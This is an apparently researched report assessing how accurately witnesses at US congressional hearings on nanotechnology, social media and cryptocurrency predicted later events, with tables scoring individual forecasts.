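Smalley was having chemotherapy for non-Hodgkin's lymphoma when he testified. In the version of his testimony that ABC-CLIO reprints, he called the treatment a "very blunt tool" and was confident that in 20 years doctors would no longer need it. He expected nanotechnology to provide "nanoscale cancer-seeking missiles" that left healthy cells alone. He added that he might not live to see it, and he died in October 2005, according to Sparks's *Introduction*.

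By June 2019, the end of the forecast period, American regulators had approved several drugs that join a cell poison to an antibody, a protein that binds to particular cells. An antibody is about ten nanometres long, so these drugs fit Smalley's description reasonably well. But they also harm healthy tissue, and most of them came from biotechnology companies that would not have called their work nanotechnology. Doctors still treated the most common form of Smalley's disease with a combination of chemotherapy drugs from the 1970s and an antibody approved in 1997, before he testified.

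In 2008, long before this forecast's deadline, Jim Heath, a chemist at the California Institute of Technology, told the Senate Commerce Committee that Smalley had been "prophetic" and that such advances were "happening now". His main evidence was one patient with advanced pancreatic cancer, who was alive and free of cancer almost two years after entering an early trial of a nanoparticle drug. Heath had been Smalley's student, directed a federally funded centre for cancer nanotechnology, and was arguing against further regulation. The drug later failed a randomised trial in kidney cancer and was not on the market by 2019.

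Smalley also told the 1999 hearing that a product could be 10 or 20 years away, and that a private investor would be "a fool" to start a company at that stage. In 2000, he co-founded a company to make carbon nanotubes.

### Kurzweil's dates

Kurzweil based his forecasts on trends, calculating that the parts in electronic and mechanical devices were shrinking by a factor of 5.6 in each dimension every decade. In early 2003, manufacturers made the best computer chips with what they called a 130-nanometre process. Two decades of shrinking at Kurzweil's rate would give about 4 nanometres, and in 2023 Apple began selling phones with "3-nanometre" chips. The match is less impressive than it looks, because these labels no longer correspond to any measurement on the chip, and the finest wires are more than 20 nanometres apart. Still, chips are clearly nanotechnology by the usual definition of features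 under 100 nanometres. Kurzweil had said that mechanical technologies were shrinking at the same rate, but cars, washing machines and buildings mostly don't meet that definition.

His forecast about computing capacity can be checked with his own figures. He estimated that the brain has 100 trillion connections, each performing about 200 calculations a second, or 20 quadrillion a second in total. The fastest supercomputer passed that figure in 2013, and the fastest in 2022 reached about 50 times that figure. Other researchers' estimates of the brain's capacity differ enormously, so this result applies only to his.

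He was wrong about how the chips would work. He expected silicon to give way to three-dimensional circuits made of carbon nanotubes in the 2010s and told the committee this was now "a mainstream view". Engineers at MIT did build a working nanotube processor in 2019, but it had only about 14,000 transistors, compared with billions in an ordinary phone.

Congressman Brad Sherman asked each witness how many years nanotechnology would take to produce an intelligence surpassing any human's. He advised them to choose a distant date because "we will forget your answer in less than a decade". Kurzweil said 26 years, Peterson 25 to 30 and Colvin 45. Winner said he hoped it would never happen.

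Kurzweil's answer implies a date of 2029, and the 30 percent margin gives a range from 2021 to early 2037. By late 2026 AI systems outdid the best people in much of mathematics and programming, though not at everything, so his forecast looks far better than it must have sounded in 2003. Colvin's range starts in late 2034, so she will have been too pessimistic if such a machine arrives sooner.

But Kurzweil may turn out right partly for the wrong reason. He expected scientists to work out the brain's design in the 2020s and use it as the software for machine intelligence. Today's AI came mostly from training artificial neural networks on enormous amounts of text and other data. Brain mapping is much further behind. In 2024 researchers published the complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, while a human brain has about 86 billion.

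Kurzweil's medical forecasts depend on tiny robots. He wrote that by 2030 visiting a website would mean entering a virtual world, because robots in the brain's blood vessels would replace the signals from people's senses. 2030 is still a few years away, but no one has put such a robot into a person.

His forecast about nanoparticles, which seemed to interest him less, held up much better. He described their benefits as "far more limited" than those of true nanotechnology, but thought they might be most useful for delivering drugs. The most widely used COVID-19 vaccines in the United States carry their genetic instructions in fatty particles about 100 nanometres across, which are made by ordinary chemistry without molecular machines.

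### Toxic particles and the public

Colvin accurately warned that scientists did not know how nanomaterials would affect health. Researchers have since found that the risk depends on the material, so there was no single answer to give legislators about whether nanoparticles were safe. In 2008 British scientists reported that long carbon nanotubes injected into the abdomens of mice caused asbestos-like inflammation, and in 2014 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified one type as possibly carcinogenic. The evidence on sunscreen, Colvin's main everyday example, was more reassuring, because most studies found that its mineral particles hardly penetrate healthy skin.

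She based her forecast of public reaction on a comparison with genetically modified food. She told the committee that the industry had gone from "wow" to "yuck" to "bankrupt", and Kurzweil, Winner and several members also treated it as a cautionary tale. Consumers and governments in Europe had rejected these foods, but the rejection was mostly confined to that continent and the industry was far from bankrupt. Farmers around the world planted about 68 million hectares of genetically modified crops in 2003 and about 190 million in 2019.

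No comparable backlash against nanotechnology followed, but early safety research probably didn't prevent one by reassuring the public. In a 2006 poll, about seven in ten Americans said they had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology. They may not have cared, since it reached them inside products they already bought. Colvin also had a stake in her advice, because the centre she directed did the kind of research she wanted Congress to fund.

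### The trillion-dollar market

Colvin's written statement mentions "the dream of a trillion-dollar industry" without giving a source or date. The figure came from the NSF. The report in which Smalley mocked tiny robots, edited in 2001 by NSF officials Mihail Roco and William Bainbridge, forecast worldwide sales of about $1 trillion a year in 10 to 15 years. Politicians and industry groups shortened this forecast to "$1 trillion by 2015".

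Roco and Bainbridge reached their total by adding estimates for separate industries, some of which came from personal communications with companies. The main items were about $340 billion for materials, $300 billion for electronics, $180 billion for drugs, $100 billion for chemical catalysts and $70 billion for aerospace. The figure for drugs was half the value of the industry's output, because they expected about half of that output to depend on nanotechnology. The forecast therefore included the full price of products that used nanotechnology, however small its contribution.

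Two consulting firms later produced very different estimates of the nanotechnology market in 2014. Lux Research, whose surveys had some NSF funding, counted $1.6 trillion in sales of products that incorporated nanotechnology. BCC Research counted about $26 billion for nanotechnology itself, roughly one-sixtieth as much. A $25,000 car with $10 worth of nanoparticles in its paint can add $25,000 to the broad total but only $10 to the narrow one.

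The forecast was right by its editors' definition, but about 40 times too high if the market means only nanomaterials and the tools for making them. Even by their own definition, the editors deserve limited credit, because chip makers were about to shrink their transistors below 100 nanometres anyway. Once they did, the whole chip industry, with sales of about $335 billion in 2015, counted as nanotechnology. Much of the trillion dollars therefore came from relabelling existing industries, which is probably not what legislators pictured when they heard the forecast.

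### What Congress did with the advice

The House passed H.R. 766 by 405 votes to 19 four weeks after the April hearing. After negotiations between the House and Senate, Congress passed the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act, and President Bush signed it on 3 December 2003. The Act, which gave the March witnesses what they wanted, authorised about $3.7 billion over four years for five agencies, although Congress still had to approve the spending each year.

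Some of the April witnesses' advice also appears in the Act. The bill as introduced called for research on "societal and ethical concerns". Colvin had warned that agencies would take this to mean social science alone, and the Act added environmental concerns by name. Winner had asked for panels of ordinary citizens, and the Act required the programme to hold public discussions through "citizens' panels" and "consensus conferences", the two terms he had used. The Act also listed AI that exceeds human capacity, Sherman's subject, among the concerns to consider. Other people were lobbying for similar changes, so the hearing may not have been the only cause, but such close matches between testimony and law are unusual.

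Congress did not adopt the fixed share of the budget that Colvin and Kurzweil had recommended for environmental, health and safety research, but spending on it rose anyway, from about 3 percent of the initiative's budget in 2005 to more than 5 percent in the early 2010s. The NSF also funded two university centres on nanotechnology and society. In 2008 one of them helped run citizens' panels at six places around the country, with 74 participants in all, but there is little sign that the panels' recommendations changed federal policy.

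Peterson asked for a feasibility review and got a weaker version of it. The House bill called for a study of "molecular manufacturing", but the final Act changed this to "molecular self-assembly", a process in which molecules arrange themselves and which chemists already used routinely. The National Academies, which advise the government on science, considered Drexler's ideas anyway. In their 2006 report, they concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict what such manufacturing systems could do, and recommended funding experiments to find out.

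## Were the witnesses on social media right?

On 11 July 2006 a House subcommittee held a hearing on the Deleting Online Predators Act. The bill aimed to keep children off social networking sites in schools and public libraries that took the E-rate, a federal discount on internet access. MySpace, the largest site, had over 90 million users. Facebook was two years old and open only to people who belonged to a network such as a college, high school or employer.

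Eight witnesses testified, according to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *H.R. 5319, The Deleting Online Predators Act of 2006* (2006). Greg Abbott was the Texas attorney general, and David Zellis was a prosecutor from the home county of the bill's sponsor, Mike Fitzpatrick. Michelle Collins came from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and Parry Aftab, a lawyer, ran WiredSafety, a volunteer safety group. Ted Davis was an information technology director for the schools of Fairfax County, Virginia. Beth Yoke represented the American Library Association, Chris Kelly was Facebook's chief privacy officer, and Amanda Lenhart surveyed teenagers for the Pew Internet and American Life Project, a research group. MySpace declined to send anyone.

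Five of the eight witnesses found fault with the bill. Weigel (2006) exaggerated in reporting, in *Facebook 'Em, Danno*, that seven of them made fun of it. Davis and Yoke opposed it as written, Aftab said it would block most of the major websites, and Kelly called its wording vague. Abbott described it as an important step in his written statement, but he told members that closing off one place "probably won't achieve a whole lot", because children would go online at home or at a friend's house. Lenhart and Collins took no position. Zellis endorsed the bill, though his office knew of no local case that had started on a school or library computer, and Aftab knew of none in the country.

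The House passed the bill 15 days later by 410 votes to 15. In the debate, printed in the Congressional Record's *Deleting Online Predators Act of 2006* (2006), Bart Stupak of Michigan said that 38 witnesses at six earlier hearings had never mentioned schools or libraries as a problem. He also complained that the committee had skipped its markup of this bill and spent that day marking up one about misleading thread counts in wool suits. According to *House Targets Social Networking Sites*, John Dingell, the committee's senior Democrat, said he would hold his nose and "vote for a bill that does nothing".

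The testimony changed the bill's text. The original covered sites where children "may easily" meet sexual advances, and Davis, Kelly and Abbott had all objected to that phrase. The majority removed it, but the new version covered commercial social networking sites in general, which strengthened Aftab's objection. The Senate never voted on the bill. In 2008 Congress instead required schools that took the discount to teach pupils about social networking and cyberbullying, which was much closer to what Aftab, Davis and Yoke had recommended.

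### One in five, and 50,000 predators

Members made the weakest claims at the hearing. Fred Upton, the chairman, said that one in five children online had received unwanted sexual solicitations and that 50,000 predators were prowling for children at any given moment. He repeated both figures on the House floor.

The first figure came from a real survey by the University of New Hampshire in 2000. But according to a critic quoted by NetFamilyNews, almost half of the solicitations came from other teenagers, and none led to sexual contact or assault. When the university repeated the survey in 2005, the figure was about one in seven.

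No known research supported the second figure. WNYC Studios traced it to the NBC series *To Catch a Predator*. The show's reporter had asked Ken Lanning, a retired FBI agent, about the figure and taken his answer as confirmation. Lanning said he could neither confirm nor refute it. He also remembered the same number from the early 1980s, as an estimate of children kidnapped by strangers each year, and from the late 1980s, as an estimate of people killed each year in satanic sacrifices. Researchers later put the kidnappings at 200 to 300 a year.

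*Prevalence of Online Sexual Offenses Against Children in the US* (Finkelhor, Turner and Colburn, 2022) surveyed 2,639 adults aged 18 to 28 about their childhoods. Before turning 18, 22.5 percent had received an unwanted sexual solicitation online, including from other young people. Only 5.4 percent reported grooming by an adult, and in about four-fifths of those cases they knew the adult offline. Few of the people invited took part, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Still, "one in five" is a fair estimate of how many people receive unwanted sexual messages at some point in childhood, though it overstates how many are approached by predatory strangers.

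Abbott and Zellis were right that the danger was real. Of 1,511 child sexual abuse cases that reached the courts, only 6 percent began online, but penetrative abuse was about twice as common in those cases, according to *Online-Initiated Contact and Child Sexual Abuse Severity*. Aftab told the subcommittee that cyberbullying was a bigger problem on social networks than predators. A task force that state attorneys general set up with MySpace reached a similar conclusion in 2008. But its 29 members included Facebook, Google and MySpace, which might have had to pay for any remedy, as Greenemeier points out in *Social networking pedophilia*.

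### From librarians to chief executives

In 2006 an outsider could answer most of the questions that members asked. Lenhart could telephone households to find out how many teenagers had profiles, and Davis knew what his own schools blocked. After the 2016 presidential election, Congress wanted to know what Russian operatives had posted, who had seen it and how the companies' software had spread it, and only the companies had that information.

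On 31 October and 1 November 2017, three committees questioned lawyers from Facebook, Twitter and Google. Colin Stretch, Facebook's general counsel, said that posts from a Russian organisation might have reached 126 million Americans, and that these posts made up about one in 23,000 items in people's feeds. Both numbers were probably accurate, but they give very different impressions of the problem, and no one outside Facebook could check them.

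Several senators complained that the companies had sent lawyers instead of their chief executives. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook then testified for two days in April 2018, and chief executives became regular witnesses. Five appeared together before the Senate Judiciary Committee in January 2024. Independent researchers still testified, sometimes at separate hearings, but they got much less attention.

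In September 2022 Senator Gary Peters asked executives from Meta (Facebook's parent company), TikTok, YouTube and Twitter how many engineers worked full-time on safety. None gave a figure, although he had sent the question the week before, according to The Record's *Social media hearings highlight lack of trust, transparency in sector*.

Former employees filled part of this gap. Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, testified to a Senate subcommittee on 5 October 2021 after copying thousands of pages of internal documents. Peiter Zatko, Twitter's former head of security, testified in 2022, and Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineering director, in 2023. Former staff of AI companies have since testified too.

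A whistleblower's documents are usually better evidence than the whistleblower's opinions. According to one slide Haugen disclosed, Instagram, which Facebook owns, made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such issues. The correction was fair, but the public would not have known about the research without Haugen. She also told senators when a question fell outside her work, which executives could have done more often. Whistleblowers can have a stake in the outcome too. American law offers people a share of the penalty when their tips lead to large securities fines, and Haugen had filed complaints with the securities regulator.

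The British House of Commons' Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee opened an inquiry into disinformation in 2017 and heard 73 witnesses. They included Christopher Wylie, who described in March 2018 how the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users. Mark Zuckerberg and Dominic Cummings refused to appear. But the committee used an old parliamentary power to make a visiting American businessman hand over internal Facebook papers he had obtained in a lawsuit, and then published them.

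The inquiry's best evidence therefore came from a whistleblower and from documents the company wanted to keep private. Some of the more dramatic testimony did not hold up. Britain's data protection regulator reported in 2020 that Cambridge Analytica had mostly used standard commercial methods, and found no significant work by the firm on the Brexit referendum. Parliament adopted the committee's main recommendation, an independent regulator with legal powers over the platforms, in the Online Safety Act 2023, but Congress has not passed a law as broad.

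### Twelve forecasts on social media

These forecasts are again not a random sample. James Comey was FBI director when he testified. Danielle Citron, a law professor, and Clint Watts, a former FBI agent who studied Russian propaganda, testified at the House Intelligence Committee's June 2019 hearing on deepfakes (realistic fake videos, images or recordings made with AI). Alex Roetter had been a senior engineering executive at Twitter.

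| Witness | Forecast | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aftab, 2006 | Social networking is the future of the internet | Over 3 billion people on Facebook alone by 2023 | Right |
| Aftab | Teaching children not to meet online strangers can prevent all such crimes | Lessons required from 2008, but crimes continued | Wrong |
| Yoke, 2006 | Young people will need to work where meetings take place online | Routine in office jobs since 2020 | Right |
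| Collins, 2006 | More restrictions will send teenagers to sites with fewer | Bill never became law | Cannot be scored |
| Comey, 2017 | Russia will interfere again in 2020, and perhaps in 2018 | Confirmed by US intelligence agencies for 2020 | Right |
| Zuckerberg, 2018 | In 5–10 years AI will grasp enough nuance to flag hate speech more accurately | Language models able to do this by the mid-2020s | Right |
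| Citron, 2019 | A well-timed deepfake could tip an election | No known American case | Cannot be scored |
| Citron | Awareness of deepfakes will help liars dismiss real evidence | Genuine crowd photograph called fake in the 2024 campaign | Right |
| Watts, 2019 | Foreign adversaries will use fake media against American democracy | Russian AI-made election content in 2024 | Right |
| Haugen, 2021 | Facebook won't solve its problems without help from Congress | Some new protections for teenagers, under pressure from states and courts | Partly right |
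| Haugen | In 60 years women will have brittle bones because of Facebook's choices | Due in 2081 | Not yet due |
| Roetter, 2022 | Companies will go on behaving the same way while their incentives stay the same | Feeds still built around engagement in 2026 | Right |

Most of the forecasts marked right predicted the direction of change but not its date, and several were fairly safe. Zuckerberg's is the exception, because he gave a range of years and picked a hard problem. He was right about the technology but overestimated how much his company would want to use it. In January 2025, Meta announced that it would stop scanning automatically for less serious violations and rely on users to report them.

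Aftab's failed forecast was that her own remedy, teaching children not to meet predators, would prevent "100% of these crimes". She reasoned that children went willingly to every such meeting. Some children went anyway, and offenders also found ways to do harm without meeting anyone. In sextortion, they threaten to publish a child's sexual pictures unless the child sends money or more pictures. Finkelhor and colleagues found that 3.5 percent of their respondents had faced such threats before they turned 18.

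Comey was right that Russia would return, but legislators might have taken this to mean that the 2016 campaign had worked. A team led by the political scientist Gregory Eady later matched survey answers to the Russian posts in respondents' Twitter feeds. One percent of users accounted for 70 percent of the exposure, and the team found no measurable effect on attitudes or voting. The study did not cover Facebook or Instagram.

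At the deepfake hearing, members worried mainly about the 2020 election, in which deepfakes played almost no part. In January 2024, a robocall imitating President Biden's voice told New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in their primary, which Biden won easily. Citron had also described fake sexual videos of women, including one made to silence the Indian journalist Rana Ayyub. Such videos turned out to be by far the more common harm, and in 2025 Congress passed a law that requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a complaint.

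Haugen and Roetter both blamed engagement-driven design. A platform earns more from advertising when people stay longer, so its software predicts which posts each user will react to and puts those at the top. Haugen argued that this ranking favoured divisive posts and was feeding ethnic violence in Ethiopia. The evidence on American politics is mixed. During the 2020 election, researchers working with Meta showed some users posts in chronological order instead. These users spent much less time on the platforms, but after three months their political attitudes had not measurably changed. In 2025 another team reported that moving hostile political posts down X users' feeds for ten days made those users feel slightly warmer towards the other party. Neither experiment tested how ranking affects a country close to civil war.

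### What the executives promised

Kelly told the 2006 hearing that Facebook was safer than its rivals because users could see only the profiles of confirmed friends and of people at their own school, college or workplace. Abbott praised the design, and Mark Kirk, one of the bill's sponsors, called it the way to go. Eleven weeks later Facebook let anyone aged 13 or over with an email address join. Kelly had described the site accurately and had not promised to keep it that way. In the transcript he claims "800 million users", an error for 8 million. Opening the site allowed Facebook to pass 800 million users five years later.

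Executives who testified later kept several promises that included a number or a date. Stretch and Zuckerberg said that Facebook would have 20,000 people working on security and content review by the end of 2018, and the company reported more than 30,000. In December 2021 Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, promised senators that it would have tools for parents by the following March, and it released them on time. But *The Washington Post* later reported that fewer than one in ten teenagers on Instagram had the tools switched on by the end of 2022.

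Promises to let outsiders see inside the company held up worse. In April 2018 Zuckerberg told senators that Facebook would investigate every app that had held large amounts of user data before 2014. The company suspended tens of thousands of apps. But in 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Meta had wilfully lied 26 times, including about this investigation, according to Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*. A judge then ordered the company to pay $25 billion, Scripps News reported in *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026). The case was about deceiving users, so the verdict does not establish that anyone lied to Congress.

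Zuckerberg also told Congress that independent academics would use Facebook's data to study its effect on elections. The academics waited almost two years for the main dataset. In September 2021 Facebook admitted that it had mistakenly left about half of its American users out of the data, which undermined research that some of the academics had already done.

### Data that only the companies hold

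That same month, a House Science subcommittee held a hearing on researchers' access to data. Laura Edelson, a doctoral student at New York University, was one of three academic witnesses. Facebook had shut down her accounts eight weeks earlier, saying that her project on political advertising collected data without permission. She told members, "Tobacco companies don't get to decide who does research on smoking" (Hendrix, 2021, *House Committee Explores Social Media Research and Data Transparency*).

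Edelson especially wanted impression data, which shows how many times people saw each post. Facebook's research tool, CrowdTangle, counted likes, comments and shares but not views. Suppose a false story and a true one each get 1,000 likes. If 10,000 people saw the false story and 100,000 saw the true one, people were ten times as likely to react to the false one. A researcher using CrowdTangle would see only that both had the same number of likes. Without impression data, Edelson could show that misinformation got more reactions, but not how far Facebook's software was responsible.

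The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Platform Transparency* (2022) lists five witnesses for a May 2022 hearing on the same problem. One, Brandon Silverman, had founded CrowdTangle and run it inside Facebook. Another, the Stanford law professor Nate Persily, had helped set up the academic programme that received the faulty dataset, and now wanted a law to compel access. Their experience with voluntary access gave them an unusually good basis for saying that it didn't work.

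Access has since worsened in the United States. X ended free data access for researchers in 2023. Meta closed CrowdTangle in August 2024 and replaced it with a tool that includes view counts but is open to fewer people. Congress has not passed a transparency law. In the European Union, approved researchers have been able to request internal data from the largest platforms since October 2025, and regulators fined X €120 million that December, partly for obstructing research.

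Unequal access also affects how witnesses sound. An academic with partial data has to say "may" and "could", while an executive can quote an exact figure that nobody else can check. Legislators could easily mistake that precision for reliability. Joint research between academics and companies doesn't entirely solve this problem. Other academics later found that Meta had temporarily changed its standard feed to reduce misinformation during the 2020 election experiment, which may have made the feed look less harmful than it usually was. Outside evaluators of AI companies also depend on the companies' permission for access.

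### Does social media harm teenagers' mental health?

Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, told the May 2022 hearing that social media was a major cause of a collapse in teenage mental health. Zuckerberg told the Senate in January 2024 that existing research had not shown a causal link. Researchers still disagree, and both men overstated their cases.

Haidt's side has some good evidence that social media worsens mental health. Facebook opened to American colleges one at a time between 2004 and 2006, so the economists Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin could compare students at colleges that had it with students at colleges that did not yet. They reported in 2022 that Facebook's arrival made students' mental health worse, especially depression. Zuckerberg overlooked this finding in his statement, though the students were older than most of the teenagers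 under discussion and the Facebook of 2005 was a very different product. In 2025 a team led by the paediatrician Jason Nagata reported on nearly 12,000 American children. When a child's social media use rose, depressive symptoms tended to rise the following year, but a rise in symptoms did not predict more use.

Sceptics can point to studies with the opposite result. Researchers at the University of Manchester followed about 25,000 pupils aged 11 to 14 for three years and reported in 2026 that heavier use did not predict later anxiety or depression. In experiments that ask people to give up social media, the average benefit is small and sometimes close to zero. The rise in teenage depression has also reversed. In a large federal survey, the share of American teenagers with a major depressive episode in the past year fell from about 21 percent in 2021 to 15 percent in 2024, while they kept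 using social media heavily.

The dispute is partly about what such experiments can measure. Haidt argues that a teenager who quits alone loses touch with friends still online, so the benefit might appear only if a whole group quit together. Australia has barred children under 16 from holding accounts on the main platforms since December 2025, which should give researchers a better test of his argument.

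Meta ran its own test in 2019. According to court filings that became public in November 2025, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, and the company ended the project without publishing the results. Meta says the study was flawed because the participants already believed Facebook was bad for them. The objection is reasonable, but Zuckerberg did not mention the study when he told senators what the research showed.

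Courts have started to rule on the harm to young people. In 2026 a New Mexico jury imposed $375 million in penalties after finding that Meta had hidden the extent of the harm to young people's mental health, according to Law360's *Meta Owes Another $567M To Address Harm To NM Kids*. In August a judge ruled that Meta had helped fuel the state's youth mental health crisis and ordered it to pay $567 million more for treatment and prevention, according to ABC News's *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (2026). Meta said it would appeal. A civil case requires proof only that a claim is more likely true than not, so the ruling does not settle the scientific question. But the court could compel Meta to produce internal documents, which most of the researchers who testified to Congress had never been able to see.

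## Were the witnesses on cryptocurrency right?

A cryptocurrency is digital money that works without a bank or government in charge. Bitcoin, the first, has been running since 2009. Computers around the world keep copies of a public ledger called the blockchain, which records every bitcoin payment. To pay someone, an owner signs the transfer with a secret number called a private key. The other computers check the signature and make sure the owner has not already spent the coins. Miners, people or companies running powerful computers, compete to add each new block of payments by solving a hard mathematical problem, and the winner receives new bitcoins. *Testimony of Patrick Murck* (2013) compared this to mining gold, because the supply grows slowly. The supply will stop growing in about 2140, just short of 21 million coins.

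Many buyers never handle a private key because they use an exchange, a company that swaps ordinary money for cryptocurrency and usually keeps customers' coins for them. Customers have to trust an exchange much as they trust a bank, but without deposit insurance. A stablecoin is a token meant to stay worth one dollar. Most issuers promise to hold a dollar in cash or safe assets for every token, though a few have tried to hold the price steady with software alone.

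All the forecasts in the table except Hilary Allen's come from four congressional hearings between 2013 and 2022. Allen made hers to the Senate Banking Committee in December 2021. The table is again a selection of clear forecasts, not a random sample.

| Witness | Forecast | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murck, 2013 | Bitcoin's price will become less volatile | Much smaller swings by 2025, though still larger than those of most shares | Right |
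| Murck | Lawful uses will easily swamp illicit ones | Less than 1% of traced value linked to crime in 2025 | Right |
| Brito, 2013 | Serious criminals are more likely to choose a centrally run currency than Bitcoin | Bitcoin popular for years, then company-issued stablecoins | Partly right |
| Allaire, 2013 | Digital currency is starting a 20-year transformation of finance | Due in 2033 | Not yet due |
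| Roubini, 2018 | Almost no merchant will ever use cryptocurrency for payments | Still rare in shops | Right |
| Roubini | No company or bank will ever use a public blockchain | BlackRock fund on a public blockchain since 2024 | Wrong |
| Roubini | China will use its hold on mining to manipulate Bitcoin | Chinese ban on mining in 2021 | Wrong |
| Roubini | Cryptocurrency's lack of security won't change | $1.5 billion theft from one exchange in 2025 | Right |
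| Van Valkenburgh, 2018 | Companies will soon sell tokens to the public under securities law | First approvals in 2019 and 2020 | Right |
| Allen, 2021 | Stablecoins are vulnerable to runs | Collapse of TerraUSD in 2022 | Right |
| Duffy, 2022 | FTX's clearing plan would add serious risk to markets | Plan withdrawn | Cannot be scored |
| Ray, 2022 | Not all of FTX's losses will be recovered | Customers repaid at 2022 prices, but heavy losses for shareholders | Partly right |

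### Silk Road and the hearing of November 2013

In October 2013 American police shut down Silk Road, a website where people bought illegal drugs with bitcoins. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee held a hearing on 18 November and published the record as *Beyond Silk Road* (2014). The record lists only one senator as present, the chairman, Thomas Carper, who said that virtual currencies had "confused the heck out of the rest of us, including me."

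Carper heard first from three law enforcement officials: Jennifer Shasky Calvery of FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime unit; Mythili Raman of the Justice Department; and Edward Lowery of the Secret Service. The witnesses on the second panel were Ernie Allen, who ran a centre for missing and exploited children; Patrick Murck, general counsel of the Bitcoin Foundation, which promoted the currency; Jeremy Allaire, who had just founded a payments company called Circle; and Jerry Brito of the Mercatus Center, a research institute at George Mason University. None of them argued that Bitcoin would fail. When Carper asked the second panel where they disagreed, they could find very little disagreement.

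Shasky Calvery said that Bitcoin had reportedly handled about $8 billion of transactions in the previous year, compared with $145 billion at PayPal and $245 trillion in wire transfers at Bank of America. The figures for Silk Road were less reliable. Carper said that the site had handled about $1.2 billion, while Brito put its drug sales at less than $200 million. Brito was much closer to the roughly $184 million that a court used when it sentenced the site's founder in 2015.

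Murck correctly predicted that the police would learn to investigate Bitcoin by starting from a suspicious payment and following the ledger until it led to a person. In 2019 American officials announced that they had traced bitcoin payments to the operator and users of a large child abuse website, leading to more than 300 arrests. Sarah Meiklejohn, a doctoral student at the University of California, San Diego, had already published research on linking Bitcoin addresses that belong to the same owner. She probably knew more about tracing than any of the seven witnesses, but the committee put her written statement in the appendix and she did not speak.

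Murck also said that open ledgers might prove too difficult to use for large-scale, sustained crime. Ransomware gangs, which lock victims' files and demand payment, have since used them for exactly that, as have North Korean hackers. The tracing company Chainalysis estimated that addresses linked to crime received $154 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025. This is a minimum, because Chainalysis can count only the addresses it has connected with crime. The total was less than 1 percent of all the transactions it traced, so Murck was right about the proportion, but the lawful activity has been mostly trading rather than the everyday payments he described.

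Brito reasoned that a criminal would avoid a currency that records every transaction and would prefer one run by a company willing to lie to regulators. But criminals used Bitcoin heavily for most of the next decade. By 2025 stablecoins accounted for 84 percent of the illicit value that Chainalysis traced, and companies issue nearly all stablecoins. These tokens also move on public ledgers, though, and the largest issuers freeze them when the police ask, so criminals evidently chose them for other reasons, such as a steady price.

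Allaire, who had a business to promote, gave the most useful warning of the afternoon. He told Carper that without clear rules on consumer protection, customers could be defrauded through "inadequate systems and risk management procedures around customer funds." Three months later Mt. Gox, a Tokyo exchange that had once handled most of the world's bitcoin trading, went bankrupt after losing hundreds of thousands of its customers' coins. Allaire's warning is hard to score because he said only that fraud could happen, but he had identified the handling of customer funds as the weak point nine years before FTX failed.

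Allaire was less successful at predicting his own business. Circle planned to help consumers and shops pay each other in bitcoins. It stopped selling bitcoins to those customers in 2016, and in 2018 it launched USDC, which became the second-largest dollar stablecoin. He was probably right that people would move money over the internet in a new way, but he expected them to do it with Bitcoin.

### Roubini and Van Valkenburgh, October 2018

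Bitcoin rose from about $1,000 to almost $20,000 during 2017 and had fallen by about two-thirds by 11 October 2018, when the Senate Banking Committee held its hearing. The committee's *Exploring the Cryptocurrency and Blockchain Ecosystem* (2020) records only two witnesses, whom the chairman, Mike Crapo, introduced as having "different perspectives". Nouriel Roubini, an economist at New York University, was famous for predicting the 2008 financial crisis. Peter Van Valkenburgh was the research director of Coin Center, an advocacy group that takes donations from cryptocurrency companies.

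Roubini called cryptocurrency "the mother or father of all scams and bubbles" and blockchain a glorified database. Van Valkenburgh said Bitcoin would be as significant for freedom and prosperity as the birth of the internet. He gave no date or way to measure this, so the forecast cannot be scored. When Senator John Kennedy asked how the technology had made the world better off in ten years, Van Valkenburgh conceded that the evidence was "mostly anecdotal". He gave the example of an Afghan businesswoman who paid her female programmers in bitcoins because male relatives were taking their wages.

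The two men did agree that most initial coin offerings, in which a company raises money by selling newly created tokens, were scams or broke securities law. Both also dismissed the private "blockchains" that banks were testing, which only approved users can change. Van Valkenburgh compared them to a spreadsheet.

Their main technical dispute was about scale. Roubini said that Bitcoin could process five transactions a second, while Visa could process 25,000. He cited Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the rival cryptocurrency Ethereum, for the idea that a blockchain can't be fast, secure and decentralised all at once. Van Valkenburgh replied that Buterin had described a hard problem, not an impossible one. He said that a system called Lightning could bundle thousands of small payments and record only one or two entries on the main ledger, and that Coin Center had connected it to an M&M machine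 in its office. Lightning works, but few people use it. Some newer public blockchains process more than a thousand transactions a second, though fewer and more powerful computers run them. So far Roubini looks right that faster blockchains give up some decentralisation, but too confident that nobody would accept that trade-off.

Roubini stated most of his forecasts in absolute terms. He said that no institution "under the sun" would record its transactions on a public ledger. In March 2024 BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, launched a fund whose shares are tokens on Ethereum's public blockchain. He also said that China had 75 percent of Bitcoin mining and would use that power to manipulate the currency. In 2021 the Chinese government banned mining instead. The network lost about half its computing power and recovered within months as miners moved abroad.

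He was right about payments. He argued that almost no merchant would ever use a cryptocurrency, because a fall in its price could wipe out a shop's profit margin in minutes. El Salvador tested this argument in 2021, when it made Bitcoin legal tender alongside the dollar. Few Salvadorans used it, and in 2025 the government stopped requiring businesses to accept it. In the United States, Federal Reserve surveys suggest that about 1 to 3 percent of adults use cryptocurrency for payments in a given year.

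Van Valkenburgh expected regulated funds and professional investors to make prices more rational. In January 2024, American regulators approved funds that hold bitcoin, and its price has swung less in recent years than it used to. But the price rose above $120,000 in October 2025 and then fell by about half in four months, so it isn't clear that it has become more rational.

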